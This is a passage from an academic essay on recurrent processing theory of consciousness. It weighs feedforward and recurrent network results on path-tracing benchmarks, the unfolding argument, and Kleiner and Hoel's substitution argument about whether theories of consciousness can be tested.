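How the theory classifies a feedforward system depends on how that system works. If the system recognises arrangements using detectors formed in training, then on this theory it does a great deal of base grouping but has no experience, however well it performs. A feedforward network is harder to classify if it performs the brain's successive updates in the same order, using a new layer of units for each step. The computation is arguably the same, although no unit's activity is ever revised. To classify this network, a defender of the theory would have to say whether the "interactions" in the table must run in both directions between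 the same units, and Lamme's texts don't settle that.

### What would refute the theory

The debate's organisers asked each theorist what would change their mind. According to the mediators' report in Mudrik and colleagues, Lamme first said that he had already dropped his original claim that experience requires feedback to reach V1. He then gave two findings that would falsify the theory.

Evidence against the theory would include recurrent interactions in a person who is not conscious of the information. Researchers would first have to rule out anything that might merely block access or report, such as inattention or a failure of working memory. This test is stricter than the one Lamme considered in 2006, and most of the experiments offered against the theory do not meet it.

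The other would be conscious experience without recurrent interactions. If purely feedforward processes can support experience, the paper says, "that would be a big challenge to the theory". Lamme suggested looking for such a case by using drugs or optogenetics to block feedback connections selectively. Blocking feedback would leave horizontal connections working, and he counts those as recurrent too, so the test would be more complicated.

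He also worried that the theory would lose its support if the late signals that researchers treat as signs of recurrence came from feedforward processing. A slow arousal signal from below the cortex could produce a delayed response, and so could two parallel visual pathways that run at different speeds. Lamme replies that RPT rests mainly on signals that researchers have traced to feedback by removing higher visual areas in monkeys.

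The condition about feedforward experience fits the identity reading well, since that reading rules out experience without recurrence. The organisation reading allows it. If researchers blocked every loop in a person's visual cortex and the person still organised the scene and still saw it, that would refute the identity reading but not the organisation reading. If the person saw something even though nothing in the brain was organising it, the organisation reading would fail too.

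Anyone who accepts all of these statements must accept that a feedforward network that organises a scene counts against RPT. The network has an experience if organisation is enough for experience, as the mediators' summary and the 2015 essay say, and a purely feedforward experience is supposed to count against the theory. A defender who wants to dismiss the network must either deny that organisation is enough, which fits the identity or algorithm reading, or restrict the refutation condition to brains, where the loops do the organising and an experience without them would be an experience without organisation. The restriction is reasonable, given that Lamme's proposed tests all involve brains, but a defender who adopts it concedes that a machine could see without recurrence.

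### The missing ingredient

The unqualified claim that recurrence is sufficient for experience faces likely counterexamples. Mudrik and colleagues call the search for recurrence without consciousness an "almost trivial" challenge, because some neurons surely keep interacting even in deeply unconscious states. Neurons in the spinal cord also interact recurrently, and researchers generally don't think the spinal cord contributes to conscious experience. Proponents of RPT therefore have to specify what kind of recurrence produces experience, and how much of it is needed.

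Lamme calls this the missing ingredient problem, and he thinks other theories face it too. In *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018), he noted that many of them seem to imply a high degree of panpsychism, the view that all beings, or even lifeless objects, have experience. He asked whether they need further ingredients to set a lower limit on which "beings or devices" are conscious. *Physical theories of consciousness reduce to panpsychism*, which raises the same worry about several theories, quotes his observation that the distinction between feedforward and recurrent processing "already exists between two reciprocally connected neurons". He adds that a third neuron is enough to distinguish local from global recurrence.

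Size is the most obvious candidate for the ingredient. Lamme cites EEG recordings by King and colleagues (2013), in which the amount of information shared between sites at least 10 centimetres apart on the head distinguished minimally conscious patients from patients in a vegetative state. He also cites Faivre and Koch (2014), who found that people integrated motion unconsciously over intervals of about 100 milliseconds but not over 400 milliseconds or more. A threshold of distance or duration would exclude a pair of neurons without any reference to grouping. But it is hard to see why a particular distance should matter. The 10-centimetre figure comes from a comparison of whole states of consciousness, and it doesn't obviously fit with the 20 millimetres of cortex that Lamme thinks signals must cross for someone to see the square. He wonders in a footnote whether a 10-centimetre piece of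 cortex kept alive in a dish might be conscious, which shows how little such a threshold explains. He also suggests that recurrent interactions might switch abruptly from limited to extensive integration once they reach a certain extent, but then the explanation would be the integration rather than the size.

Location is another candidate. In *A new low*, Kozuch describes the theory as holding that recurrent loops in the visual cortex are necessary and sufficient for visual consciousness "if certain background conditions obtain". The restriction to the visual cortex excludes the spinal cord, and the background conditions could exclude an anaesthetised brain. But someone would have to say what the conditions are without simply listing the cases in which people are conscious. The restriction also doesn't explain what is special about loops in the visual cortex, or what would count as the equivalent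 in an artificial system.

Learning might also be the ingredient. Recurrent processing seems to rely on NMDA receptors, molecules that help connections between neurons change with experience. Blocking these receptors reduces figure-ground signals in monkeys, and ketamine, which blocks them, impairs figure-ground segregation in people. Mudrik and colleagues qualify both the receptors and perceptual learning with "possibly" in their table.

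The remaining candidate is organisation, which has the most support in Lamme's own work. It would exclude both the spinal cord and the pair of neurons, because neither organises a visual scene. It also fits Lamme's account of anaesthesia, in which short-range interactions between neurons persist but those that express the layout of the whole scene disappear.

But if experience requires recurrence that organises, a defender can no longer say that RPT is about a kind of processing and that grouping is irrelevant. On this view, a feedforward network that organised a scene would still lack experience because it lacked recurrence. The spinal cord is a reason to think that recurrence alone is not enough, but the defender also needs a reason to think that organisation alone is not enough. The best candidates in Lamme's writings are the hardwired processes that run unconsciously, but none of them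 organises a whole scene.

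## Feedforward networks that trace paths

What feedforward networks have done so far is partial evidence of whether one could organise a whole scene. Researchers have mostly studied this with path-tracing tasks, in which the network must judge whether two marks in an image lie on the same curve. The best-known version, Pathfinder, is based on Roos Houtkamp and Pieter Roelfsema's experiments on how people trace curves, so it centres on the incremental grouping that Lamme, borrowing Roelfsema's term, links to experience.

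### Pathfinder

*Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units* (Linsley, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task. Each image shows 150 short white dashes on a black background. Some of the dashes form two winding target paths, and the rest form distractor paths a third as long. Two white circles mark ends of the target paths. The correct answer is yes if both circles are on the same path and no if they are on different paths.

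The design blocks some obvious shortcuts. Every image contains two target paths, so a network can't get the answer by finding a loose end or a lone circle. The two paths also start near each other, which makes the distance between the circles less informative. The number of possible shapes grows exponentially with path length, so memorising them quickly becomes impractical. The researchers used paths of 6, 9 and 14 dashes and generated a million images for each length, 900,000 of them for training.

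Their recurrent network had a single layer with horizontal connections. Each unit responded to a small part of the image, and at every step it exchanged inhibition and then excitation with units responding to nearby parts. After training, units tended to excite others whose preferred dashes lay in line with their own, much as neurons in visual cortex do. The network was nearly perfect at all three path lengths. It needed four steps for paths of 6 dashes, six for 9 and eight for 14. People also take longer to trace a curve when its ends are farther apart.

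Small feedforward networks did much worse. Linsley and colleagues tested 15 of them, with one, three or five layers. The one-layer networks did no better than chance on paths of 9 or 14 dashes. Most of the three-layer networks could trace paths of 9 dashes. Only one five-layer design, in which each unit received input from an especially large patch of the layer below, came close to solving the task with 14 dashes.

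Some larger feedforward networks succeeded. In residual networks (ResNets), each block of layers adds a correction to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. ResNets with 18 and 50 layers failed on the longest paths, but one with 152 layers solved them, with nearly 1,000 times as many parameters (adjustable connection strengths) as the recurrent network. Three feedforward networks designed to label individual pixels also solved all three lengths, with 200 to 400 times as many parameters as the recurrent network. One of these, the U-Net, still succeeded when the researchers cut it to a fifth of its size.

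So feedforward networks could already trace these paths in 2018. The recurrent network's advantage was efficiency, but not all recurrent networks shared it. A standard two-layer recurrent network failed on paths of 9 and 14 dashes.

### Overlapping letters

In Pathfinder, each dash lines up with the next, so a network can follow a path without knowing its overall shape. In *Disentangling Neural Mechanisms for Perceptual Grouping*, Kim, Linsley and colleagues (2019) added a task in which that strategy works badly. In cluttered ABC (cABC), two letters overlap, and the network must judge whether two marks lie on the same letter. The researchers warped and pixelated the letters, so a stroke of one often seems to continue into a stroke of the other. Knowing the shapes of letters helps to separate them.

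Kim and colleagues tested versions of one recurrent network that had different connections switched off, and compared them with several standard feedforward networks. The table shows how each network did on the hardest version of each task.

| Network | Loops | Pathfinder | cABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recurrent network | Horizontal and feedback | Solved | Solved |
| Horizontal-only version | Horizontal | Solved | Failed |
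| Feedback-only version | Feedback | Failed | Solved |
| Version without loops | None | Failed | Failed |
| ResNet-18 | None | Failed | Solved |
| ResNet-50 | None | Solved | Failed, but solved with four times the data |
| ResNet-152 | None | Solved | Failed |
| U-Net | None | Failed | Solved |

The failures don't show that a design is incapable of the task. Kim and colleagues limited the data to 60,000 images for each level of Pathfinder and 45,000 for each level of cABC to compare how efficiently the networks learned. They note that with enough data, neural networks can approximate such a wide range of functions that differences between designs matter less.

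The 2018 and 2019 results for the same designs also differ. ResNet-50 failed on the longest paths in 2018 but solved them in 2019 with far fewer images, while the U-Net solved them in 2018 and failed in 2019. The 2019 researchers trained each network 20 times with various settings and kept the best result, while the 2018 researchers kept the best of five. This may not fully explain the difference, but a feedforward network's failure on Pathfinder depends heavily on its training. A success is more informative, because a single success shows that the task doesn't require loops.

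Kim and colleagues also gave the images to 648 people, who had between 0.8 and 1.6 seconds to judge each one. People did well on both tasks, with no significant drop on the harder images. The images that were difficult for people tended to be difficult for the recurrent networks too. On the hardest Pathfinder images, the horizontal-only version accounted for 72% of the explainable variation in people's decisions, compared with 43% for ResNet-152 and 23% for ResNet-50. This is modest evidence that people trace paths using recurrence, and the success of the ResNets doesn't weaken it.

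### Results from 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work uses transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. In a transformer's attention layers, each part of the input can use information from every other part, so a signal can cross an image without passing through many layers. A transformer that classifies an image in one pass has no loops.

Researchers often test transformers on a version of Pathfinder in the Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with long inputs. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, but the network receives it as a single string of 1,024 pixels, with no information about which pixels lie above or below one another. Scores on this version aren't directly comparable with those from 2018.

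Early transformers did poorly on path tracing, and some results are still low. Among the baselines in *FLARE++* (2026), one transformer variant scores 49.98%, which is no better than guessing, and another scores 71.71%. *Converting Transformers into DGNNs Form* (2025) reports 88.43% for a modified transformer called Converter.

Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues showed in *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena* (2025) that the training had been a large part of the problem. They gave a transformer a better way of encoding position and used altered copies of the training images to prevent overfitting. It then performed about as well across the benchmark as the best specialised systems. One of these, MEGA, which combines attention with a simple recurrence, scores 96.01% on Pathfinder.

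A larger version, Path-X, has images of 128 by 128 pixels and is much harder for transformers. According to *Complex-valued Phase-Coherent Transformers* (2026), standard transformers still score at chance on it under the benchmark's rules, while an attention-based network with an added recurrence reaches 92.71%. The earlier networks that solved Path-X also contained a recurrence.

That looks like good evidence that long paths need loops, but many of these recurrences are linear, and a linear recurrence can be replaced by a feedforward calculation. In a typical case, the network keeps a state $x$ and updates it with each new pixel $u$:

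$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$$

Here $A$ and $B$ stay fixed once training is over. If the state starts at zero, then after three pixels it is

$$x_3 = Bu_2 + ABu_1 + A^2Bu_0$$

This is a weighted sum of the pixels, which a feedforward layer can compute directly. Engineers often train such networks in the feedforward form because it is faster. Miralles-González and colleagues also trained such feedforward layers without requiring the weights to follow the pattern a recurrence would produce, and performance across the benchmark didn't fall. The results on Path-X therefore show a weakness of standard transformers more than a need for loops.

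General-purpose systems are much less reliable at following lines. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models had to follow a wire on a circuit board and list the coloured dots along it in order. No wires crossed, yet the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got only 76.7% of the lists right. A common mistake was to start on the correct wire and then jump to a neighbouring one.

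The researchers then used a single spiral and wound it more tightly. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 20.3%, while people's fell only from 100% to 98.6%. Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering raised its accuracy on the tightest spirals by 55.5 percentage points, but most of the other models gained much less. These results show that a system can be good at many visual tasks without being able to follow a line reliably, as people can in new images without special training. But newer models may do better, and Hong and colleagues didn't train any of these models on the task, so the results don't show that feedforward networks can't trace lines.

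Feedforward networks can trace paths of the lengths used in 2018, and transformers can do well on the small Long Range Arena images when researchers train them suitably. Grouping in these tasks therefore does not require recurrence. There is good evidence, though, that recurrence lets systems do such grouping with fewer resources and learn it more easily. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte argue that this could explain why brains use loops, since reusing the same neurons over several steps saves space, energy and connections. But this explanation gives no reason to think that loops produce experience.

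### What a correct answer shows

A network succeeds on Pathfinder by giving the correct yes-or-no answer for each image, after training on many similar images generated by the same program as the test images. Even the recurrent network that solved both of Kim and colleagues' tasks was trained separately on each.

A network can also get many answers right without following a whole path. Miralles-González and colleagues tested a six-layer network in which each layer could combine information from at most 30 pixels away along the string. After six layers, a unit could draw on only five or six rows of pixels in either direction. The network still scored 72.28% on the small Pathfinder images, almost halfway between guessing and MEGA's score. Local cues evidently help with some images, but they are a less plausible explanation for near-perfect scores, especially on the larger images from 2018.

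A person looking at a Pathfinder image sees each dash as part of a path, and the paths as lying in front of a dark background. This organisation lets them answer many questions about the image, such as which path is longest or whether two distractors are parallel. A network that outputs only yes or no might represent none of this organisation.

In *Stable and expressive recurrent vision models*, Linsley, Ashok and colleagues (2020) trained networks to mark every pixel of the path that began at a white dot. The score was the area shared by the marked region and the true path, divided by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match scored 1. On paths of 14 dashes, the recurrent network scored 0.98 and a feedforward control scored 0.78. When the researchers tested networks trained on this length on other lengths, recurrent networks trained to settle into a stable state did far better than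 a six-layer feedforward control.

The feedforward control's score of 0.78 reflects the weights it learned in training, not a limit on what feedforward networks can do. The control had a separate layer for each of the recurrent network's six steps, so with the right weights it could have performed exactly the same computation. Recurrence wasn't enough for success either, since several recurrent networks that the researchers trained by a different method scored between 0.50 and 0.71.

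### Does the gap protect the organisation reading?

The organisation reading implies that a feedforward network would experience a scene if it organised the scene as well as a person does. A defender of this reading can reasonably reply that Pathfinder networks organise far less than a person does. They give one answer about one pair of marks, so their success doesn't commit anyone to saying that they see.

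I think this reply works for the yes-or-no results but is weaker as a general defence, because feedforward networks already produce fuller descriptions of images. When Linsley and colleagues wrote in 2020, such networks dominated a large benchmark for labelling photographs, including a task in which a network assigns every pixel to an object or a background region. Their own recurrent network did better than the leading feedforward one, but both were labelling whole scenes. Those labels still leave out much of what people see, such as surfaces that continue behind other objects. The networks therefore organise less of a scene than people do, but nobody has shown that loops are needed to make up the difference.

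Lamme's examples also make it hard to set a high standard for what counts as organisation. He holds that even seeing a single black line involves it. If that is enough, a network that links 14 dashes into a path and separates them from the clutter is plausibly organising something too. A defender of the theory could require the organisation of a whole scene, but would then have to explain why a person looking at a single line meets that standard.

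The best way to settle the matter would be to look inside the feedforward network and check whether its units respond differently to the same dash when it belongs to the marked path and when it belongs to a distractor. A monkey's eye movement is also a very limited answer, and Lamme's evidence that the monkey's brain has organised the image comes from recordings in V1.

Hong and colleagues did something similar with a smaller vision-language model. They trained simple classifiers on activity in its vision encoder, the part that first processes the image. From activity at one dot on a path, a classifier could identify the next dot's colour 57.0% of the time when the path was alone, but only 36.6% of the time when two other paths ran nearby. It could still identify the current dot's colour every time. The encoder therefore carried some information about how the path continued, but that information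 was fragile. Proponents of the organisation reading would find it much harder to dismiss a network that carried this information robustly throughout the image.

### What it means for the other readings

None of these results directly conflicts with the identity reading, which holds that a network without loops has no experience, however well it scores. But without further conditions, this reading implies that the recurrent network that failed on 9 dashes has a better claim to experience than the ResNet that solved 14. That is strange, though not contradictory, if grouping was what made recurrence seem important.

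On the algorithm reading, how a network solves Pathfinder matters more than how well it scores. A network might use a huge stock of detectors for different arrangements of dashes. Kim and colleagues suggest that feedforward networks rely on such templates, which would explain why the variety of possible paths makes the task so hard for them. This would be hardwired grouping on a large scale, and on that reading it wouldn't produce experience. A deep network might instead extend the path a little in each layer, which would be much closer to incremental grouping.

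We can't tell from the scores which of these methods the networks used. Deeper networks did better on long paths, which we would expect if each layer extends the path, but also if later units simply need to take in more of the image. The weak match between the ResNets and people's decisions suggests a difference in method, but it doesn't show what the ResNets were doing.

### Removing a reason for the theory

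Feedforward success can still count against RPT indirectly. Someone might have found the theory plausible partly because grouping seemed impossible without recurrence. If feedforward networks can group, that person has lost a reason to believe the theory, even though no experiment has contradicted it.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Let $N$ be the claim that grouping needs loops, and suppose that someone gives it a probability of 0.5. They think feedforward success, $S$, has a probability of 0.05 if $N$ is true, since a network might find a shortcut, and 0.6 if $N$ is false. After a success, Bayes' theorem gives

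$$P(N \mid S) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.08$$

Suppose also that they give RPT a probability of 0.4 if grouping needs loops and 0.2 if it doesn't. Their initial probability for RPT is then 0.30. If success matters to RPT only through its effect on $N$, the new probability is

$$P(\text{RPT} \mid S) \approx 0.08 \times 0.4 + 0.92 \times 0.2 \approx 0.22$$

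The person's confidence in $N$ drops sharply, but their confidence in RPT falls by only about eight percentage points. Evidence against $N$ alone can't lower it below 0.20, the probability they give RPT if grouping doesn't need loops. If they would give RPT the same probability whether or not $N$ is true, their confidence in it doesn't change.

With the same numbers, if the networks had failed, $N$ would have risen to about 0.70 and RPT to about 0.34. Anyone who would have treated that failure as support for RPT therefore has to treat the networks' success as evidence against it. The most important success dates from 2018, and someone who already took it into account should learn much less from another network that solves a similar task.

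Defenders of RPT can reply that their confidence has always rested on evidence about brains, not on $N$. For example, late V1 activity disappears when a monkey misses a figure. A ResNet's score does not weaken that evidence.

This reply is right about how brains group, but it doesn't fully defend the claim about experience. The brain experiments mostly didn't separate recurrence from organisation, which would matter less if no system could organise a scene without recurrence. This is one reason someone might give RPT a lower probability when $N$ is false, even if all their evidence comes from brains.

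A defender can avoid the reduction with another reason to prefer recurrence to organisation. Lamme's proposal that recurrent activity triggers the synaptic changes behind learning might provide one, since it doesn't depend on whether a machine can group without loops. The defender's confidence after the Pathfinder results should then depend on how convincing they find that link between learning and experience.

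## The feedforward copy of a recurrent network: the unfolding argument

A defender of RPT can dismiss a path-tracing network because it answers only one kind of question. It would be much harder to dismiss a feedforward system that behaved like a person in every experiment on consciousness, for example by saying it saw a textured square whenever a person would. The unfolding argument rests on the claim that such a system is possible.

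### The four premises

The 2018 version of the argument was a short conference paper about recurrent processing. In 2019 Doerig and colleagues published a full version about causal structure theories, which hold that whether a system is conscious depends on how its parts affect one another, not on the function they perform. Doerig and colleagues count RPT among these theories, along with Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT). IIT assigns each system a number, φ, that measures how much its causal structure integrates information. A feedforward system always has a φ of zero, so according to IIT it has no experience.

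The argument has four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, and in research on consciousness these depend on people's reports of their experience.
2. For any recurrent system, there are feedforward systems with the same input-output function, which means that they give the same outputs for the same inputs. The reverse is also true.
3. An experiment can't distinguish two systems with the same input-output function unless it measures their internal workings, such as brain activity.
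4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the brain basis of consciousness is what they are trying to discover.

A feedforward system that gave exactly the reports a person would give would pose a problem for causal structure theories. If theorists accept that the system is conscious, their theory is false. If they deny it, their only reason is the theory itself, because the person and the system produce the same experimental results. Doerig and colleagues conclude that causal structure theories are either false or outside science. They add that researchers could not choose between such theories, since a system's reports would never show whether RPT or IIT had classified it correctly.

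Doerig and colleagues apply this reasoning to the experiments on textured figures. A feedforward network could report the figure exactly when a person does, although RPT implies that the network has no visual experience. A recurrent network could give the same reports as a person who misses the figure, although RPT implies that this network has an experience. They argue that the figure-ground experiments therefore can't support RPT, since reports of the figure can occur without recurrence and recurrence can occur without those reports.

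To add loops to a feedforward network without changing what it does, they insert a recurrent device, followed by feedforward layers that undo its effect on the signal. In 2018 Doerig and colleagues had used a simpler example of recurrence without consciousness, the knee-jerk reflex, which runs through a loop between muscle and spinal cord. Proponents of RPT already need further conditions to exclude the spinal cord, and the same conditions might exclude the inserted device. The feedforward copy is a harder case for them because it has no loops to which such conditions could apply.

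### Unrolling a network by hand

A small example shows how to make such a copy. Five pixels lie in a row, and each is on ($x_i = 1$) or off ($x_i = 0$). The network has to find out whether an unbroken line of lit pixels runs from pixel 1 to pixel 5. It has one unit for each pixel. Activity starts at pixel 1, so $h_1(0) = x_1$ and the other four units start at 0. At every step, each unit then follows the same rule:

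$$h_i(t+1) = x_i \cdot \max\big(h_{i-1}(t),\, h_i(t),\, h_{i+1}(t)\big)$$

A unit is active if its pixel is on and either it or a neighbour was active one step earlier. The units at the two ends have only one neighbour each. The network is recurrent because unit 1 influences unit 2, which influences unit 1 at the next step.

The table shows the activity of the five units for two images.

| Step | Image 11111 | Image 11011 |
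|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10000 | 10000 |
| 1 | 11000 | 11000 |
| 2 | 11100 | 11000 |
| 3 | 11110 | 11000 |
| 4 | 11111 | 11000 |

In the first image, activity reaches pixel 5 in four steps. In the second, it stops at pixel 2 because pixel 3 is off. Pixels 4 and 5 are on, but their units never become active.

To unroll this network, we build four layers of five units, one layer for each step. Every unit receives its own pixel, as before, but the other signals now come from the layer below. Unit 3 in layer 2, for example, receives pixel 3 and the activity of units 2, 3 and 4 in layer 1. The starting values go into layer 1. The table also describes the unrolled network if we read steps 1 to 4 as layers 1 to 4.

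No signal in the new network returns to a unit that has already responded, yet the network gives the same answer as the original for all 32 possible images. It needs 20 units instead of 5. For a row of 100 pixels, it would need 9,900 instead of 100.

Other methods without loops can get the answer with less computation. Activity reaches pixel 5 only if all five pixels are on, so a single unit that fires when all five are on is enough, as is a list of the 32 images with the correct answer for each. Neither has anything corresponding to activity spreading along a line, whereas the unrolled copy reproduces every intermediate state of the recurrent network in the same order.

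### Exact copies and approximations

Doerig and colleagues support their second premise with universal approximation theorems, which Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved for feedforward networks in 1989 and Anton Schäfer and Hans Georg Zimmermann proved for recurrent networks in 2006. Roughly, a large enough network of either kind can approximate any input-output function as closely as we like. The theorems establish that a suitable network exists but don't require its internal steps to resemble those of the network it matches, so the single unit that detects five lit pixels would satisfy them as well as the unrolled copy does.

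The psychologist Marius Usher argued in *Refuting the unfolding-argument on the irrelevance of causal structure to consciousness* (2021) that the theorems may show feedforward and recurrent networks to be equivalent only for static functions from input to output. In his view, the networks may still differ in how their activity develops over time and in how they respond to structural changes.

One reason for this doubt is that a recurrent network's output depends on its earlier state as well as its current input. The brain can even produce a dream with very little input. Unrolling can handle much of this problem if we give the copy the original's starting state as an extra input and give each layer the image from the corresponding step. The copy can then follow a changing scene, or run with no image, for as many steps as it has layers. Networks whose connections change while they run raise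 a further difficulty.

The row of pixels also shows where Usher's point about structural changes holds. Doerig and colleagues treat magnetic pulses and implanted electrodes as additional inputs, which the copy has to handle as the original does. The copy can do this for brief interventions. Suppose that all five pixels are on and a pulse silences unit 3 at step 2. Activity falls one step behind and has not reached pixel 5 by step 4. Silencing unit 3 in layer 2 of the copy has the same effect.

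Permanent damage, however, affects the two networks differently. If unit 3 of the recurrent network stops working, activity can never get past pixel 2. The copy has four versions of unit 3, and it still gives the right answer if it loses any one of them except the one in layer 2. To imitate the loss of one unit in the recurrent network, an experimenter would have to remove every version of that unit from the copy.

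So the copy responds exactly as the recurrent network does to inputs and brief pulses, but not to lasting damage to individual parts. This difference doesn't affect the two systems' reports in an ordinary masking experiment. It matters only if a system's response to damage bears on whether it has experience.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue for a similar view. They write that a recurrent system, its unfolded version and a lookup table (a stored list of answers) are equivalent if we compare only the inputs and outputs of whole systems. They think a comparison relevant to consciousness must also include what happens inside each system when someone intervenes on its parts. Anyone who agrees can accept the mathematics of unfolding and still reject the claim that only inputs and outputs count as evidence.

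### Why a path-tracing network is not such a copy

According to RPT, a ResNet that solves Pathfinder has no experience. Its yes-or-no answers don't suggest that it has any, so they don't conflict with the theory.

To create a conflict, the network would have to produce everything that leads researchers to attribute experience to a person. It would have to report a masked square when the mask comes late and miss it when the mask comes early. When shown a different image in each eye, it would have to report one image, then the other, as people do. It would also have to describe what it is like to see red or hear rain, and keep doing so whatever else a researcher asked.

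The practical example from Doerig and colleagues also falls short of this. A feedforward network reached superhuman scores on Atari video games in 2013, and a recurrent network did the same in 2015. But two systems can get similar scores while making different moves, and a game score is not a report of experience.

A full copy would also be enormous. If, for illustration, a region of cortex had 100 million neurons and the copy needed one layer for every millisecond, copying one second of activity would take 100 billion units, which is more than the number of neurons in a human brain. Doerig and colleagues accept that nobody will probably ever observe an unfolded cortex. Like Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, they think brains have loops to save space and energy. They add that recurrence may therefore be a good marker of consciousness in people without being the same thing as consciousness.

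Proponents of the unfolding argument hold that it needs only the possibility of a feedforward copy. That possibility is enough to show that reports don't logically depend on recurrent loops. But a merely possible system can't refute recurrent processing theory unless we also have a reason to think it would be conscious. The only reason offered is that it would report being conscious, and critics of the argument have mostly disputed how much evidence such a report would provide.

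### Whether the copy's reports are evidence

Critics including Naotsugu Tsuchiya and the philosopher Niccolò Negro object that the argument neglects first-person experience. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, called for a science of causal structure theories that goes beyond functionalism and behaviourism. Researchers know that they are conscious without consulting anyone's report, and they rely on this knowledge when they interpret other people. For example, a researcher expects an alert volunteer to see a bright, unmasked picture because the researcher would see it in the same position.

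Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, replied that science depends on measurement. Researchers can measure experience only through reports, brain activity and the relationship between them, so private certainty can't be the foundation of a theory. They also argued that IIT undermines itself, because its axioms depend on people's reports of their experience, but it separates experience so completely from anything measurable that we could no longer trust those reports. Doerig and colleagues had illustrated this separation with a system that, according to IIT, would experience the smell of ham while reporting that it saw a cat.

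The charge of self-refutation is hard to apply to RPT because RPT has no such axioms. But Lamme wants to give neural evidence the same weight as behavioural evidence, which conflicts with the premise that brain activity can't indicate consciousness in advance.

Lamme could answer that he isn't assuming anything. Recurrence and reports agree in the clear cases, so he relies on recurrence when the report is doubtful, such as when someone misses a figure through inattention. Scientists often extend the use of an instrument in this way, and the answer is reasonable for people. But it doesn't help much with the feedforward copy, whose reports are no more doubtful than an attentive person's. To overrule them, Lamme would need evidence that recurrence is a better guide than clear reports, and he can't get that from the experiments he started from.

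Critics have a stronger reply: a report is good evidence only if the speaker has no reason to deceive, the connection between experience and speech is intact, and the speaker resembles us in relevant respects. A feedforward copy would meet the first two conditions as far as we could tell, but its internal structure would be very unlike ours. On this view, researchers should test theories of consciousness on humans and closely related animals, and be cautious about everything else.

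The problem with this reply is the word "relevant". A researcher who discounts the copy's reports because it has no loops is assuming that loops matter to experience, which is the point in dispute. Some critics point to the cerebellum, whose wiring is largely feedforward and which seems to contribute little to human consciousness. But the cerebellum doesn't organise visual scenes either, so we can't tell from it whether consciousness depends on recurrence or on that organisation.

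Researchers can avoid the circularity by suspending judgement about whether the copy has experience. They would then also have to suspend judgement about RPT's claim that a feedforward system has no experience. That would leave a theory of brains like ours, which is still substantial and is the part of RPT that the experiments on people and monkeys can support.

RPT is also testable, which suggests that Doerig and colleagues go too far when they place causal structure theories outside science. Lamme's proposal to block feedback suggests a test. If a person still reported seeing normally without any working loops in the visual cortex, that would be evidence against RPT. A theory can be refutable in people even if nobody can check some of its other implications.

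But Lamme's proposal makes the copy harder to ignore, because it counts the report of a person without working visual loops as evidence of experience. A theorist who accepts that report can't reject the copy's reports merely because the copy has no loops, and would have to point to some other difference between the person and the copy. The obvious one is that the rest of the person's brain is still an ordinary, recurrent human brain.

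### The substitution argument

Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, agree that the problem is serious, but they blame the way researchers test theories of consciousness in general. Their substitution argument includes unfolding as a special case.

Call the data from an experiment $o$. Part of it, $o_i$, concerns the internal workings of the system, such as brain recordings. A theory uses this part to predict what the system experiences, and the set of experiences compatible with the prediction is $pred(o)$. Another part, $o_r$, contains reports or other behaviour, and from this the researcher infers an experience, $inf(o)$. The theory fails a test when

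$$inf(o) \notin pred(o)$$

Kleiner and Hoel assume that the theory is minimally informative, meaning that for any prediction it makes, some other internal data would lead to an incompatible prediction. They also assume that internal data and reports are independent, meaning that the internal data could change while the reports stayed the same.

Given the two assumptions, for any report, such as "I see a square", there are two possible systems that both give the report but about which the theory makes incompatible predictions. Because the reports are identical, the researcher infers the same experience in both systems. That experience can't fit both predictions, so either the theory is wrong about at least one system or the researcher's inference is wrong. Since this holds for every possible report, Kleiner and Hoel conclude that either the theory is already false or every inference from reports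 to experience is mistaken.

For RPT, the two systems could be a person and a feedforward copy. Kleiner and Hoel mention that the second system could also be a Turing machine, which can in principle carry out any computation, or a very different artificial neural network that produces the same outputs. The same argument applies to a theory that places consciousness in a global workspace if some system without a workspace could give the same reports.

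Kleiner and Hoel prove that a theory also can't escape by tying experience directly to what a system can report. If the reports completely determine the data from which the theory makes its predictions, then either the predictions already conflict with the inferences, and the theory is false from the start, or no conceivable result could make them conflict, and the theory is impossible to refute. They think this may apply to some versions of global workspace theory.

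The strength of the first result depends on which systems we compare. Among ordinary, alert people, internal data and reports don't seem fully independent, since a mask that removes the signs of feedback usually also changes what people report. They become independent once we include artificial copies and treat the copies' reports like our own. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether we should trust the copies' reports as much as ours.

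Kleiner and Hoel reject the proposal to draw inferences only from humans. They object that it would make the behaviour of every other creature worthless as evidence, even if an animal acted as though in pain and a theory implied that it felt nothing. This is a good objection to a strict humans-only rule, which RPT could hardly adopt when so much of its evidence comes from monkeys. It is weaker against the view that behaviour counts for less in systems less like us. On that view, a monkey's eye movements could be good evidence, an octopus's behaviour somewhat weaker evidence, and a feedforward machine's statements weaker still.

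They also suspect that internal data can vary independently of reports within human brains, especially when researchers intervene with magnetic stimulation. Lamme discussed a similar case, in which cautious monkeys failed to report figures although recurrent signals were present, while other monkeys had failed to report them when those signals were absent. The behaviour was the same, but RPT's predictions differed. Lamme kept the prediction and rejected the inference from a missing report to a missing experience, which is one of the two choices that Kleiner and Hoel's theorem allows. The monkeys' caution gave him an independent reason to reject it, but nothing comparable explains why a feedforward copy would sincerely report a square that it didn't experience.

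Kleiner and Hoel see two possible ways to avoid this problem. Internal data and reports might depend on each other only partly, although they know of no current theory or method of testing that works like this. Or experience might affect physical events in ways that no one could predict from physical causes alone, which most neuroscientists would be reluctant to accept.

### Which versions of RPT the argument reaches

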